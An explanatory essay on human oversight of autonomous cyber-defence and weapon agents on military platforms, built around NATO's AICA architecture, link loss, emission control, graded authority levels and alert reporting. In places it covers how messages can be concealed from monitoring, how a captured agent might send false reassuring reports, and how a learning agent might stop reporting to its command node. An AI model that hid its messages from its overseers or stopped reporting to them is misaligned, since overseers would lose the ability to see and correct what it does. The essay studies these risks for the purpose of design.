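# Human oversight of autonomous agents on military platforms: when agents act alone and when they defer

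## Agents, command nodes and operators: who decides what

Military vehicles, vessels and aircraft increasingly carry software that can act without waiting for a person. Some of it defends the platform's own computers against hostile code, some steers, and some helps to find and attack targets. Human oversight means that people can see what this software does, direct it and stop it. On a battlefield they usually do this over a radio link, which an enemy can block or tamper with.

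An uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance flight might lose radio contact with its base. Ten minutes later, a program in its flight computer rewrites a configuration file outside any maintenance period, and the computer's security software flags the change as a possible intrusion. The program may be hostile, or it may be a legitimate part of the autopilot that a technician updated in a hurry that morning. Quarantining it would either stop an intruder or disable something the aircraft needs to stay in the air. Someone at the base could probably settle the question in a minute by checking the maintenance log, but the aircraft has no way to contact them.

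The onboard agent, the command node and the operator share authority. The onboard agent is the software aboard the platform. A NATO research group's report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), defines an agent as software that resides on one or more computing devices, perceives its environment and takes purposeful actions on that environment, and on itself, to achieve its goals. The command node is an off-platform command-and-control (C2) post that can query and direct agents. It may be automated, so its answers are not necessarily human decisions. The operator is a person with authority to direct, restrict or stop the agent.

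Operators usually sit at the command node, though one might be aboard a crewed platform. But Kott, Théron and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect people riding in a vehicle to have the skills or the time to fight malware in its computers.

The agent can read file systems and network traffic faster than a person can, but the operator knows what the mission is for, what the maintenance crew did and whether losing the aircraft that day would matter. The hard cases arise when nobody can combine both kinds of information in time.

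### Agents that defend computers and agents that move or shoot

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, who chaired the NATO group, sorted the intelligent machines he expected in ground warfare between 2035 and 2050 into seven types. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) lists munitions, vehicles that carry soldiers and supplies, information collectors, software that interprets intelligence, software that plans operations, network managers and cyber-defence agents. Cyber-defence agents work inside computers, where they delete, quarantine and deceive. Kott argued that none of the other types could survive without them, because all are targets for malware.

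The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) describes two separate efforts by the US research agency DARPA. One is a competition for systems that find and patch software vulnerabilities on their own, and the other aims to build agents that fly air combat missions beyond visual range.

In the NATO design, a cyber-defence agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. That limit is less clear when the computer flies the aircraft, because a deletion can have the same result as a wrong rudder movement. Kott, Théron and colleagues use the example of an uncrewed aircraft, where the agent protects the main computers and those inside the actuators, sensors and communication equipment. They leave the detection of abnormal physical behaviour to other monitoring functions. The agent may therefore judge a program correctly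 but still be badly placed to judge how removing it will affect the flight.

### Denied, degraded and corrupted links

Kott, Théron and colleagues assume that an adversary can deny, degrade or corrupt a communications link in combat, and each condition calls for a different response. A denied link carries nothing, a degraded link carries too little or carries it too late, and a corrupted link carries false or altered messages.

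When its link is denied, an agent has only the orders it left with, so its next step depends on what people decided, or failed to decide, before departure. When the link is degraded, the agent can still communicate, but poorly. It has to choose what to send and how long to wait for a reply, and permission to quarantine a program is of little use once the program has copied itself elsewhere. A corrupted link is more dangerous because it appears to work, and a well-formed instruction to stand down may come from the enemy.

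No single rule of obedience covers every case. An agent that obeys every message it receives does no harm by doing so when the link is denied, but lets the enemy take control of the platform when the link is corrupted. An agent that ignores every message once in doubt keeps the enemy out, but also shuts out an operator who is trying to stop a malfunction. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it, reduces the problem but does not remove it, because an enemy who has got inside the command node can send properly authenticated orders.

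Silence can also be deliberate. *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (McGovern, 2025) quotes the official US definition of emission control (EMCON) as "the selective and controlled use of electromagnetic, acoustic, or other emitters", with the aim of keeping command working while giving enemy sensors little to detect. McGovern, a US Army captain, acknowledges that the stricter the level of EMCON, the less leaders can control manoeuvre, pass on guidance or receive updates. Navies face the same choice "to radiate or not to radiate", according to a 2023 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute.

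Under EMCON, unlike under jamming, an onboard agent can often still receive orders while sending no questions. It could break the silence for a serious enough reason, but doing so might reveal the platform's position to the enemy, so the agent must weigh that risk before asking for help. Human forces prepare for long silences by agreeing on the plan beforehand. McGovern recounts a 1988 exercise in Germany in which the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles over 150 kilometres in 42 hours under radio listening silence. Military police and staff teams at the halts controlled the movement, and a rehearsal had given everyone the same understanding of the plan. An agent under EMCON likewise needs instructions complete enough that it seldom has to ask.

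Agents that control vehicles and weapons already routinely lose contact with their operators. Russian forces jam the connections between Ukrainian drones and their control stations. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, August 2026) reported that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish a combat task after jamming has cut off the operator.

### The NATO design and its condition on human control

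For agents that defend computers, the subject took shape in a NATO research task group, IST-152, which worked from September 2016 to September 2019. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) describes its members as scientists from 11 countries. The group's main product was a reference architecture for an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), which describes the parts such an agent would need and how they would work together. To the group's knowledge, no agent with these capabilities was available when it published.

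The design assumes that enemy malware will get into NATO platforms and that at least one computer on the platform is already compromised or suspected to be. It also assumes that jamming or radio silence will make contact with friendly forces intermittent and at times impossible. The conventional arrangement, in which local sensors send data to a central site where analysts decide what to do, is therefore often unworkable. Instead, an agent on the platform must find the malware and destroy or degrade it, mostly without help from a human expert.

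Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, also argue for autonomy on grounds of speed. Some military systems tolerate so few failures that the response to an attack must start at machine speed, faster than humans can decide. This argument supports autonomy even when an operator is connected, whereas the argument from isolation supports it only while the link is down.

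Kott, Théron and colleagues require that a person, aboard the platform or far from it, be able to "observe, direct, and modify" what the agent does when necessary and when conditions allow. A remote controller should also be able to update the agent's software. On request, the agent must report data from which the controller can infer how far to trust it. They concede that remote control is "often impossible" because communication is difficult. Kott, writing alone, had already said that human control "will often be impossible".

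The requirement is therefore conditional, and it does not apply in the situation for which the group designed the agent. The agent must function alone "when necessary", but the requirement does not specify who judges the necessity, and on an isolated platform only the agent can. The architecture allows an agent that cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion to consult other agents, a command node or possibly a human. Theron and colleagues list such a call to a supervisor as one way an agent can avoid harming the systems it protects. However, Kott, Théron and colleagues describe the division of response planning and selection between an agent and a command node as "not yet studied". Their requirements for stealth and reporting also conflict, because any report to a controller could reveal the agent to malware on the same computer.

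### Acting wrongly and deferring wrongly

The agent on the silent aircraft can act when it should defer, and lose the aircraft by quarantining part of the autopilot over a false alarm. It can also defer when it should act, and wait for the base while an intruder takes over the steering. Given the same evidence, a setting that makes one error rarer will usually make the other more common.

Kott, Théron and colleagues accept that agents will take harmful actions. An agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and good design can only reduce the risk. They argue that in war this risk must be weighed against the death and destruction the enemy will cause if the agent does nothing.

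A simple calculation makes the weighing explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged program is hostile, *D* the damage it will do if it is hostile and stays in place, and *H* the harm of removing it if it is innocent. Assume that removing a hostile program works and costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*)*H*, the expected cost of doing nothing is *pD*, and acting is better when

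*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*).

If the two harms are equal, the agent need only be more than 50 per cent sure before it acts. If removal could bring down the aircraft, while the malware could at most read its camera, *H* might be ten times *D*, and the agent should be about 91 per cent sure. If the malware could steer the aircraft into friendly troops, *D* might be ten times *H*, and about 9 per cent is enough.

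The hard part of this calculation is estimating its inputs. *D* and *H* depend on the mission, which the operator understands better than the agent. An attacker controls some of the evidence used to estimate *p*, and can trick the defender into doing the damage by making innocent software look hostile. Asking the base first would improve the estimate, but only if the answer arrives before the harm occurs.

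Kott, Théron and colleagues also use the argument more broadly, in trying to show that AICA escapes the long-standing criticisms of "good viruses". These are programs that spread from machine to machine to do something useful, and security researchers had long objected to them. The group replied in part that the drawbacks of having such an agent must be weighed against the damage an enemy would do without one. That may well justify building the agent, but it does not show that any particular deletion is right.

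The balance changes again for weapons, because an agent's error may kill civilians, whereas a cyber-defence agent that removes the wrong file on its own platform mostly harms the force that stood to gain from its action. The law also limits how much civilian harm a commander may accept for military advantage. In the report of an IST-152 workshop in Prague, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) judge the risk from an agent by its reach and impact, which for a weapon are its range and the damage it can cause. Where a system can kill, they expect either much tighter scrutiny or limits on what the agent may do, and they envisage a human with final authority over lethal decisions. They also suggest physically separating the weapons from everything the agent controls, so that even a rogue agent could not use them.

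They treat supervision as one of several restrictions on autonomy. It includes manual overrides and actions that the agent cannot carry out without outside input. They acknowledge that these limits may leave a system unable to do its job. An agent that needs human input but has no communications link will always defer, even when it should act.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on military autonomy describes the human role in a decision in terms of a "loop", the cycle from observation to action. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, defines three categories of robotic weapon in these terms. A robot with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A robot with the human out of the loop selects targets and delivers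 force without any human input or interaction.

These terms also apply to cyber defence. An agent with a human in the loop proposes a quarantine and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts without waiting, but an analyst watches and can countermand it. With the human out of the loop, it acts unsupervised. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (2013), point out that the official US term "autonomous weapon system" covers both weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with the human out of the loop.

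DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Defense Department should drop the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". One objection is that a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet directed by a pilot in another aircraft, whom one official described as "calling plays". A pilot who calls a play might be in the loop for whatever the jet does next, or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the phrases don't distinguish good oversight from bad, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is as much "in the loop" as someone who understands the decision. Human Rights Watch had already recognized part of this problem, and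 classed weapons under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

Both complaints apply to the silent aircraft. The operator who set the agent's permissions before take-off is in the loop if "the loop" means the whole mission, but out of it if it means the decision about one program. Jamming can also move an operator with an override from on the loop to out of it within minutes, although nobody has changed the agent. The phrases are still useful shorthand, but they describe an agent only when the state of its link is also given. This is one reason designers set different levels of authority for different actions and circumstances.

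In cyber defence, governments appear to keep a human in the loop for now. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reviews the defensive AI that governments have publicly disclosed, and every system it covers detects and alerts while an analyst retains authority over each action. Research is moving towards more autonomy. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes British, American and Canadian defence work on self-defending military platforms, with fully autonomous cyber defence as the stated goal. In 2019, Théron and Kott estimated that everyday military use of AICA-type agents was at least 10 to 15 years away.

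In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which, according to the Congressional Research Service, the attackers allegedly automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work and left people to make choices such as which targets to pursue. Some researchers doubt that it was so autonomous. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what autonomous agents can do and people's means of using them responsibly. They also argue that one attacker can deploy an agent with little infrastructure, while a defender has to integrate it, validate it and coordinate its use across an organisation. An analyst who must approve every countermeasure may be too slow against an attack that moves as fast as a language model can write, even with a perfect communications link.

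## Grading authority by action and by state of the link

In a chapter of the Prague workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier asked how operators could work with remote agents when bandwidth is short or emission control restricts transmission. They proposed grading an agent's authority for each action, taking the state of the link into account. Their four levels of authority differ mainly in what an agent needs from outside before it may act.

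The levels come from research on pilots. Hourlier had helped to develop a model of how people conserve attention by anticipating, turning repeated work into routine, relying on rehearsed procedures, and delegating. The French company Thales had tested the model in a cockpit demonstrator. LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier extended it to software agents by analogy, and report that this was the most controversial part of their proposal. The cockpit tests involved pilots, so they are weak evidence about agents working out of contact.

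### The four levels

Level 1 consists of reflex routines, which the agent carries out entirely by itself, possibly without reporting them. The authors presume that the operator cannot override these routines. The operator's role is to know beforehand which reflexes the agent has.

At Level 2, the agent has several routines available, and someone must tell it which to run. One-way communication is enough for this order. If no order arrives, the agent's sensors trigger a default procedure that people prepared in advance. The operator knows the defaults and can override them when communications allow.

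At level 3 the agent follows a decision tree that people have tested beforehand, but at certain points it needs information that it cannot gather itself. If that information is missing, the agent has no default action and waits. The paper's example is a missile fired over the horizon with targeting data from a satellite.

At Level 4, delegation, the agent reports that it cannot do a task and passes it to another agent or to a human. Most writers use "delegation" to mean humans passing tasks to agents, as in Hagos, El Alami and Rawat's *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024).

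LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier tie all four levels to the emission control in force, but they don't list which level suits which condition. Much of this can be inferred from the radio contact each level needs. A reflex needs none. A level 2 routine needs at most one incoming message, so an aircraft that is forbidden to transmit can still take orders. Level 3 works under radio silence only if the command node sends the data without being asked. Delegation needs an outgoing report, unless the recipient is on the same platform. Stricter emission control therefore pushes decisions towards reflexes and defaults, just when the operator has the least information about what the agent is doing.

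### Four decisions on one aircraft

The allocations in the table are invented for illustration. They are for an uncrewed aircraft with two agents. One defends the aircraft's computers, and the other flies the aircraft and controls its weapon.

| Action | Agent that starts it | Level | Who decides with the link up | Who decides with the link down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an ordinary file that matches known malware | Cyber-defence agent | 1 | The agent | The agent |
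| Shut down a radio that may be compromised | Cyber-defence agent | 2 | The operator | The agent, following its default: shut the radio down only if a second one works |
| Change route because the navigation computer is under attack | Cyber-defence agent, which cannot steer | 4 | The operator, or the flight agent if the operator assigns it the task | The flight agent, within limits set before take-off |
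| Fire at a target beyond the aircraft's own sensors | Flight and weapon agent | 3 | The operator, using targeting data from elsewhere | Nobody: the aircraft does not fire |

Shutting down the radio differs from the other actions because it can change the state of the link. If the aircraft has only one radio, an operator who orders the shutdown cannot make any later decisions. Designers must also decide how long the agent waits before it treats an order as missing, and what the aircraft does when it loses contact.

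The table's entry for firing combines two requirements. Level 3 requires information, which an automated satellite feed could supply without a human decision. The operator's role comes from the workshop report's separate proposal to leave lethal decisions to a human. Placing an attack at level 3 therefore doesn't guarantee human judgement. It also offers little protection against a corrupted link, because false coordinates would meet the agent's need for information as well as true ones.

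### Reflexes that no operator can override

LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier presume that operators cannot override a reflex, but offer little argument beyond remarking that reflexes make autonomy possible. The need for speed is a good reason to let the agent act without asking, but not to stop an operator from releasing the file a minute later.

Others would reject the presumption outright. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, argues that human commanders must be able to intervene in an action, redirect it or terminate it at every level. LeBlanc and Losiewicz themselves later worked with Kott and colleagues on the AICA architecture. A reflex that stays locked while the link is working would not meet that architecture's condition on human control.

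Security provides a better argument. An override is also a way in, and an enemy who has captured the command node could use it to release malware that the agent had just quarantined. An extension of the calculation in the previous section can weigh this risk. With *p*, *H* and *D* as before, let *c* be the share of mistaken quarantines that the operator would reverse in time, and *f* the chance that an enemy could use the override to free a hostile program. The override is worth having when

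(1 − *p*)*cH* > *pfD*.

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure and the operator would catch half of its mistakes. For an ordinary file, *D* might be ten times *H*, and an override is worth having only if *f* is below 1 in 380. For part of the autopilot, *H* might be ten times *D*, and an override is worth having if *f* is below about 26 per cent. Denying the operator an override can therefore be reasonable where mistakes do little harm, but it is hard to defend where a mistake could bring down the aircraft.

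*f* also changes during a mission. It should be much lower on the ground, where technicians can connect to the aircraft directly, than in the air, where orders come by radio. A designer could therefore let technicians switch off a reflex before take-off but lock its setting during flight.

People also need stronger grounds for trusting a locked reflex beforehand, since nobody can correct it afterwards. The workshop report suggests several ways to limit an agent's errors, including formal proofs of what it can do, extensive testing, and three separate implementations that vote on the next action. These methods should be easier to apply to a narrow routine than to an agent that plans and learns.

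### When one action fits two levels

The table lists quarantining a file as a reflex, but nobody would let the agent quarantine a file that is part of the autopilot as a reflex. The same operating-system command belongs at level 1 or level 2, depending on what the file does. LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier give no rule for such cases.

One possible rule is to apply whichever level requires more outside input. This prevents the agent from using a minor permission to do something major. But if the link is down and the doubtful case goes to level 3, which has no default, the agent does nothing however strong its evidence becomes. An attacker who knew the rule would try to hide malware in files that the agent may not touch alone.

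Often a designer can instead split the action so that the agent can take a reversible step at once. The agent might cut a suspect program off from the network automatically, stop it only under an order or a default, and delete it only with a human's approval. Splitting the action won't help if the autopilot needs the network to fly, so someone has to work out each program's dependencies before the mission. If the agent judged for itself which files were critical, it would in effect be setting its own level of authority.

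### Older scales of automation

Schemes for grading authority usually start from the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the human does the whole job. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human time to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10, the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

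In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied levels of automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A cyber-defence agent might collect logs with no human help, yet only recommend which program to remove. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each choice of level first by its effect on people, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the automation's reliability and the risks of a wrong action.

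Neither scale includes the state of the link. If a routine runs on order while the link is up and by default when it is down, it sits near the middle of the 1978 scale in the first case and near the top in the second. A level in the scheme of LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier is better understood as a rule for moving along the 1978 scale when communications change.

The sharpest military criticism of levels of autonomy came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called studies of levels "counter-productive" and urged the Department of Defense to abandon them. The task force had seen the services spend time and money reconciling definitions. It thought levels focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly suggested that a vehicle could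 stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a system can be at more than one level at once because it runs several functions together, some with a human in the loop and some without. The task force also blamed popular versions of Sheridan's work, which had turned a vocabulary for describing human-machine interaction into a series of development goals.

The task force proposed replacing levels with three questions about each design: which people at which rank the autonomy serves, how the division of work changes during the mission, and what the design sacrifices for its gains. One trade-off it listed is between efficiency and thoroughness, where the danger is that a system becomes locked into the wrong plan. A level 2 default saves time and transmissions but carries this danger, because the aircraft may follow it long after the reason for it has gone.

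Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the task force's criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which lists as a myth the idea that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for development plans. Human-factors researchers later had a similar argument in a special issue of a journal, summarised in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed the criticisms, and others replied. Sheridan himself doubted that dividing work between humans and machines could become a science, and expected design to remain largely a matter of experience and trial and error. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

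Defenders of levels of automation answered that the levels still have predictive value. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that a model based on the degree of automation could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in places and elaborated it in others. The dispute concerns the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works but makes matters worse when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the effect appears in complex real-world settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their critics had not properly tested it. Endsley keeps the level of autonomy as one design choice among several in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*.

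The task force's objections apply only partly to the four-level scheme, which grades actions rather than whole vehicles and accounts for the operator's situation. They apply more directly to another chapter of the same workshop report, which predicts standard classes of agents and suggests limiting each military system to certain classes. The task force's framework guides people who design and buy systems, but an agent whose link has just failed still needs a rule for what it may do next, and a short list of levels can supply one.

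### Newer military schemes

INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes five levels of autonomy and where human authority lies at each. People exercise that authority at the moment of action at the lower levels, and through design, authorisation and policy at the higher ones. Level 5 covers adaptive systems that direct themselves in complex environments. Strategic oversight at this level no longer reaches the moment of execution, and the remaining safeguards are institutional control, validation before deployment and limits in doctrine. The risks INSS lists at this level include escalation and uncertainty about who is responsible.

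INSS grades systems by how far human judgement is removed from the action, while LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier grade actions by what the agent needs at that moment. A drone that runs a simple default when the link is down ranks high on the INSS scale by one measure, because no human is present at the decision, and low by another, because it adapts very little. The INSS scale is more useful for determining who is accountable for a decision, and the older scheme from LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier is more useful for programming the agent.

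*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, has four pillars instead of levels: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. An article in War on the Rocks about aircraft flown by AI agents proposes a manual that would classify risk by how hard a task is for the agent, using probabilities instead of gut instinct. This would add a measure of difficulty, which the four levels lack. An agent may be far more likely to get one route change wrong than another, even if both need the same information and have the same default.

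### Command by intent

Defaults cover only foreseen situations. For the rest, armies have long relied on command by intent, in which the commander sets the purpose and limits in advance and subordinates choose the means. Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, ask how far this can work when some subordinates are machines. In their account, intent consists of goals, priorities, rules and constraints. Commanders also assign roles and decide who may make which decisions.

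For the silent aircraft, the intent might be to complete the surveillance flight, keep the aircraft out of enemy hands and protect its recordings. The cyber-defence agent could choose whether to quarantine a program, isolate it or leave it alone, without an instruction for every file. But the goals can conflict. If protecting the recordings requires shutting down a computer that the aircraft needs for its return, the agent must have a way to determine which goal takes priority.

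A human crew would probably guess the commander's preference. Kott and Alberts doubt that machines can, because machines cannot understand unstated preferences. Commanders tend to be vague and rely on unspoken assumptions, and will find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as formal as a machine requires. But being formal allows machines to point out inconsistent goals before the mission starts. INSS likewise holds that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent. Language models have made it easier to instruct a machine in ordinary words, but an isolated agent that misreads its instructions has nobody to correct it.

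Intent also goes out of date. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, expects priorities, objectives and rules of engagement to change rapidly. He also expects that people will, at best, directly control only whether an agent takes a specific destructive action. The agent that most needs a current statement of intent may then be the one that nobody can reach. A time limit on each permission would help. For instance, authority to change route might last the whole flight, while authority to shut down a radio might lapse after two hours.

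Many current proposals depend on authority that people grant in advance. In a defence paper, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a US policy organisation, says autonomous systems should act on "human-defined and human-bounded conditions", which it calls guidance given upstream. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls for doctrine to define the extent and type of human involvement. Deveraux goes further and argues that humans are always in control of lethal autonomous weapons, because people design the weapons, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them.

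*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, disputes that this is enough for weapons. It accepts that autonomy is valuable when communications fail, but points out that no human can then act as a fail-safe. It asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions. The main question is whether a decision made before launch still counts as control over an attack hours later. It plausibly does for a fixed target in an empty area, but that is much harder to argue when civilians may have arrived since the operator last saw the target.

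Many uncrewed platforms still depend on a continuous link to a human operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls this dependence a critical weakness of all today's uncrewed systems, though some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts off their operators. For the platforms that do depend on the link, removing the weakness means deciding which of the operator's powers to hand over before departure and which should lapse when contact is lost.

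## How agents report alerts

An operator who has handed decisions to an agent depends on its reports to learn how it is handling them. In the AICA report, Kott and colleagues show how this reporting might work by describing an imagined attack on a parked military vehicle. Each agent in the example is a cyber-defence agent that protects one of the vehicle's systems. The vehicle management system controls the driving, the battle management system carries orders and the positions of friendly and enemy forces, and the communications system runs the radios.

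### An attack on a parked vehicle

The vehicle is in camp for routine maintenance. Technicians connect test equipment to its internal network without knowing that the equipment carries malware, which copies itself into the vehicle management system. The agent there logs the logins, file transfers and configuration changes but doesn't alert anyone. This is reasonable because ordinary maintenance involves all of these. The log doesn't depend on any outside link, and it later helps show how the malware got in.

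Once the technicians have disconnected their equipment, the malware searches for the battle management system by probing other computers for open ports, the numbered channels on which they accept connections. The agent in the vehicle management system detects this port scan and warns the agents in the other systems, which can then watch more closely. It also alerts the vehicle management system, which starts diagnostics. The command node receives a notice that the vehicle may not be fully ready for operations, so a commander could keep it in camp. If the link to the command node were down, the internal warnings would still arrive and the diagnostics would start, but the commander would keep relying on a vehicle that might be compromised.

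The notice leaves the vehicle through the battle management and communications systems, which are the malware's next two targets. If the malware has already captured either one, it could block or alter the notice. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, expects sophisticated malware to degrade or fake a system's communications with its monitoring centre as one of its first actions. A command node therefore can't treat silence, or even a reassuring message, as proof that a vehicle is free of malware.

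The malware detects the diagnostics and breaks into the battle management system, where it changes a configuration file. The agent there recognises that the change is unscheduled or unauthorised and calls for more diagnostics, and a second notice goes to the command node. An agent at the command node detects that notices are becoming more frequent and sends status queries to the agents on the vehicle. It could compare their answers with reports from other vehicles that used the same test equipment. If the link were down, nobody could make that comparison, and the other vehicles would get no warning.

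Next the malware attacks the communications system. The agent there has already received warnings about two other systems, so it sets the communications system to refuse any configuration change that lacks the elevated privileges needed for system recovery. This stops the malware from hijacking a radio channel. It would work even if the vehicle lost its outside link, because the warnings came from inside the vehicle. But the restriction depends on the system's ability to tell a genuine recovery order from a forged one.

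Finally, the agents isolate their systems from the vehicle's control networks and begin automatic recovery. The maintenance team receives an alert, finds the malware and uses the logs to work out what happened. A vehicle on the move without a link could not reach such a team. Isolation may also cut off further reports, because the agents sent their earlier notices through two of the systems they have now isolated. An agent should therefore send its last report before it isolates the radio.

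The agents on the vehicle detect, warn, restrict and isolate without waiting for the command node, and Kott and colleagues describe no order that followed from the status queries. The link to the node matters mainly for protecting other vehicles and for decisions that the agents cannot make, such as whether to send the vehicle out. The example illustrates a design and is not evidence that real agents would detect the port scan. The architecture leaves the mechanism for raising an alarm to later research.

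### One master agent or several equal ones

The agents in the parked vehicle are equals that warn one another. Kott and colleagues also describe a centralised arrangement, in which a master agent evaluates all the data and makes the decisions. The client agents on the other systems can then be simple scripts that send data and carry out commands. A master agent would learn of both the port scan and the changed file, and could connect them without outside help. The command node would need to query only one agent and read one report.

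The master agent is a single point of failure. In the parked vehicle, it might well have been in the vehicle management system, the first computer the malware reached. The clients can be full copies of the master, ready to take over if it fails. This helps if the master stops working, but not if malware captures it and keeps sending normal-looking reports, because nothing would trigger the replacement.

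When agents are equal, losing one doesn't disable the rest, and an agent cut off from the others can still protect its own system. But they have to negotiate who does what and maintain a shared picture of the situation, which requires more messages and more complex software. They may also disagree. In another of the AICA report's examples, one agent warns a second about a malicious service that both of their computers run. The second agent may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, agree only if the first agent takes over one of its tasks, or ignore the warning. That freedom is useful if the first agent is mistaken or compromised, but the sender can't assume that a delivered alert has led to action.

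US Army researchers Erdelyi and Ahiskali point out in *Management and Orchestration of Autonomous Cyber Things* that the NATO group did not provide an overall scheme for managing many agents. They propose an intermediate layer of "controllers", which would collect information from groups of agents, translate between their protocols and pass the results to an operations centre. They consider it unrealistic for millions of devices to send all their raw data to the centre. Controllers reduce the traffic but bring back some of the master agent's weakness, and they acknowledge that an attack on the controllers could compromise the whole management system.

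Whichever structure the vehicle uses, its agents and the remote centre can interfere with each other. For example, the centre might restore a file just as an agent quarantines it. Kott calls for a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the agent to the centre and back, and another for coordinating them when both are acting.

### Reporting without being noticed

An agent may have to hide its reports both from malware on the vehicle's network and from enemy radio receivers. Hiding a report from one doesn't necessarily hide it from the other.

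Kott and colleagues propose that when an agent detects a system compromised by malware, it opens a hidden, encrypted channel to the agents it still trusts. It warns them not to believe data from that system or send it anything sensitive, and they agree on a recovery plan. In the parked vehicle, by contrast, diagnostics start on the infected computer, and the malware responds by moving to another. The agent might have done better to prepare the other systems' defences before calling for diagnostics, but that would also have given the malware more time to work undisturbed.

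*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes how an agent could disguise a report to the command node. The agent encrypts the message, splits it into small pieces, blends them into ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The command node's network address also keeps changing, and every friendly agent can calculate the new address. The paper proposes running the agent outside the operating system it protects, so that malware inside that system can't detect it.

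Disguising a message as ordinary traffic works only when there is ordinary traffic. A vehicle under emission control may be transmitting nothing, so even a perfectly disguised message would be a new radio signal. The agent can instead store its reports, and De Lucia and colleagues want agents to keep compressed records of attacks and countermeasures and upload them on returning to an area where power and bandwidth are less scarce. These records can improve later defences, but they arrive too late for anyone to help with the current attack. People should therefore decide before departure which alerts justify breaking radio silence. An alert about an intruder in the steering computer probably does, but one about a successfully quarantined file does not.

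After hours of jamming, an agent that learns from experience might learn that messages to the command node achieve nothing, and stop sending them even when the link returns. De Lucia and colleagues give this as an example of learning that designers should prevent.

### What an alert should contain

Short messages are easier to hide and more likely to get through a degraded link, but they must still contain enough for someone to act on. In the Prague workshop report, Kott and colleagues propose that agents share what they have blocked and allowed, the signatures they used to decide, the actions they took and the effects they expect. Kott adds the decision process and the information that went into it. Neither list includes a deadline, though an operator needs one to overrule the agent in time.

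A compact alert could have five fields. The example below is invented, and uses the changed file in the parked vehicle's battle management system.

| Field | Example | How it helps the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unscheduled change to a configuration file in the battle management system | The operator can check the maintenance log |
| Confidence | 50 per cent probability that the change is hostile | The operator can weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting |
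| Action taken | Locked the file and warned the other agents | The operator can reverse the action or leave it in place |
| Action proposed | Disconnect the battle management system from the vehicle's network | The operator can approve it, forbid it or choose something milder |
| Time left to object | Until 14:32:30 | The operator can judge whether there is time to check first |

If designers agree on codes for the common events and actions, such a message could probably fit into about 100 bytes, including authentication data. The deadline should be a clock time, because "90 seconds" would mislead an operator if a poor link had already delayed the message by a minute.

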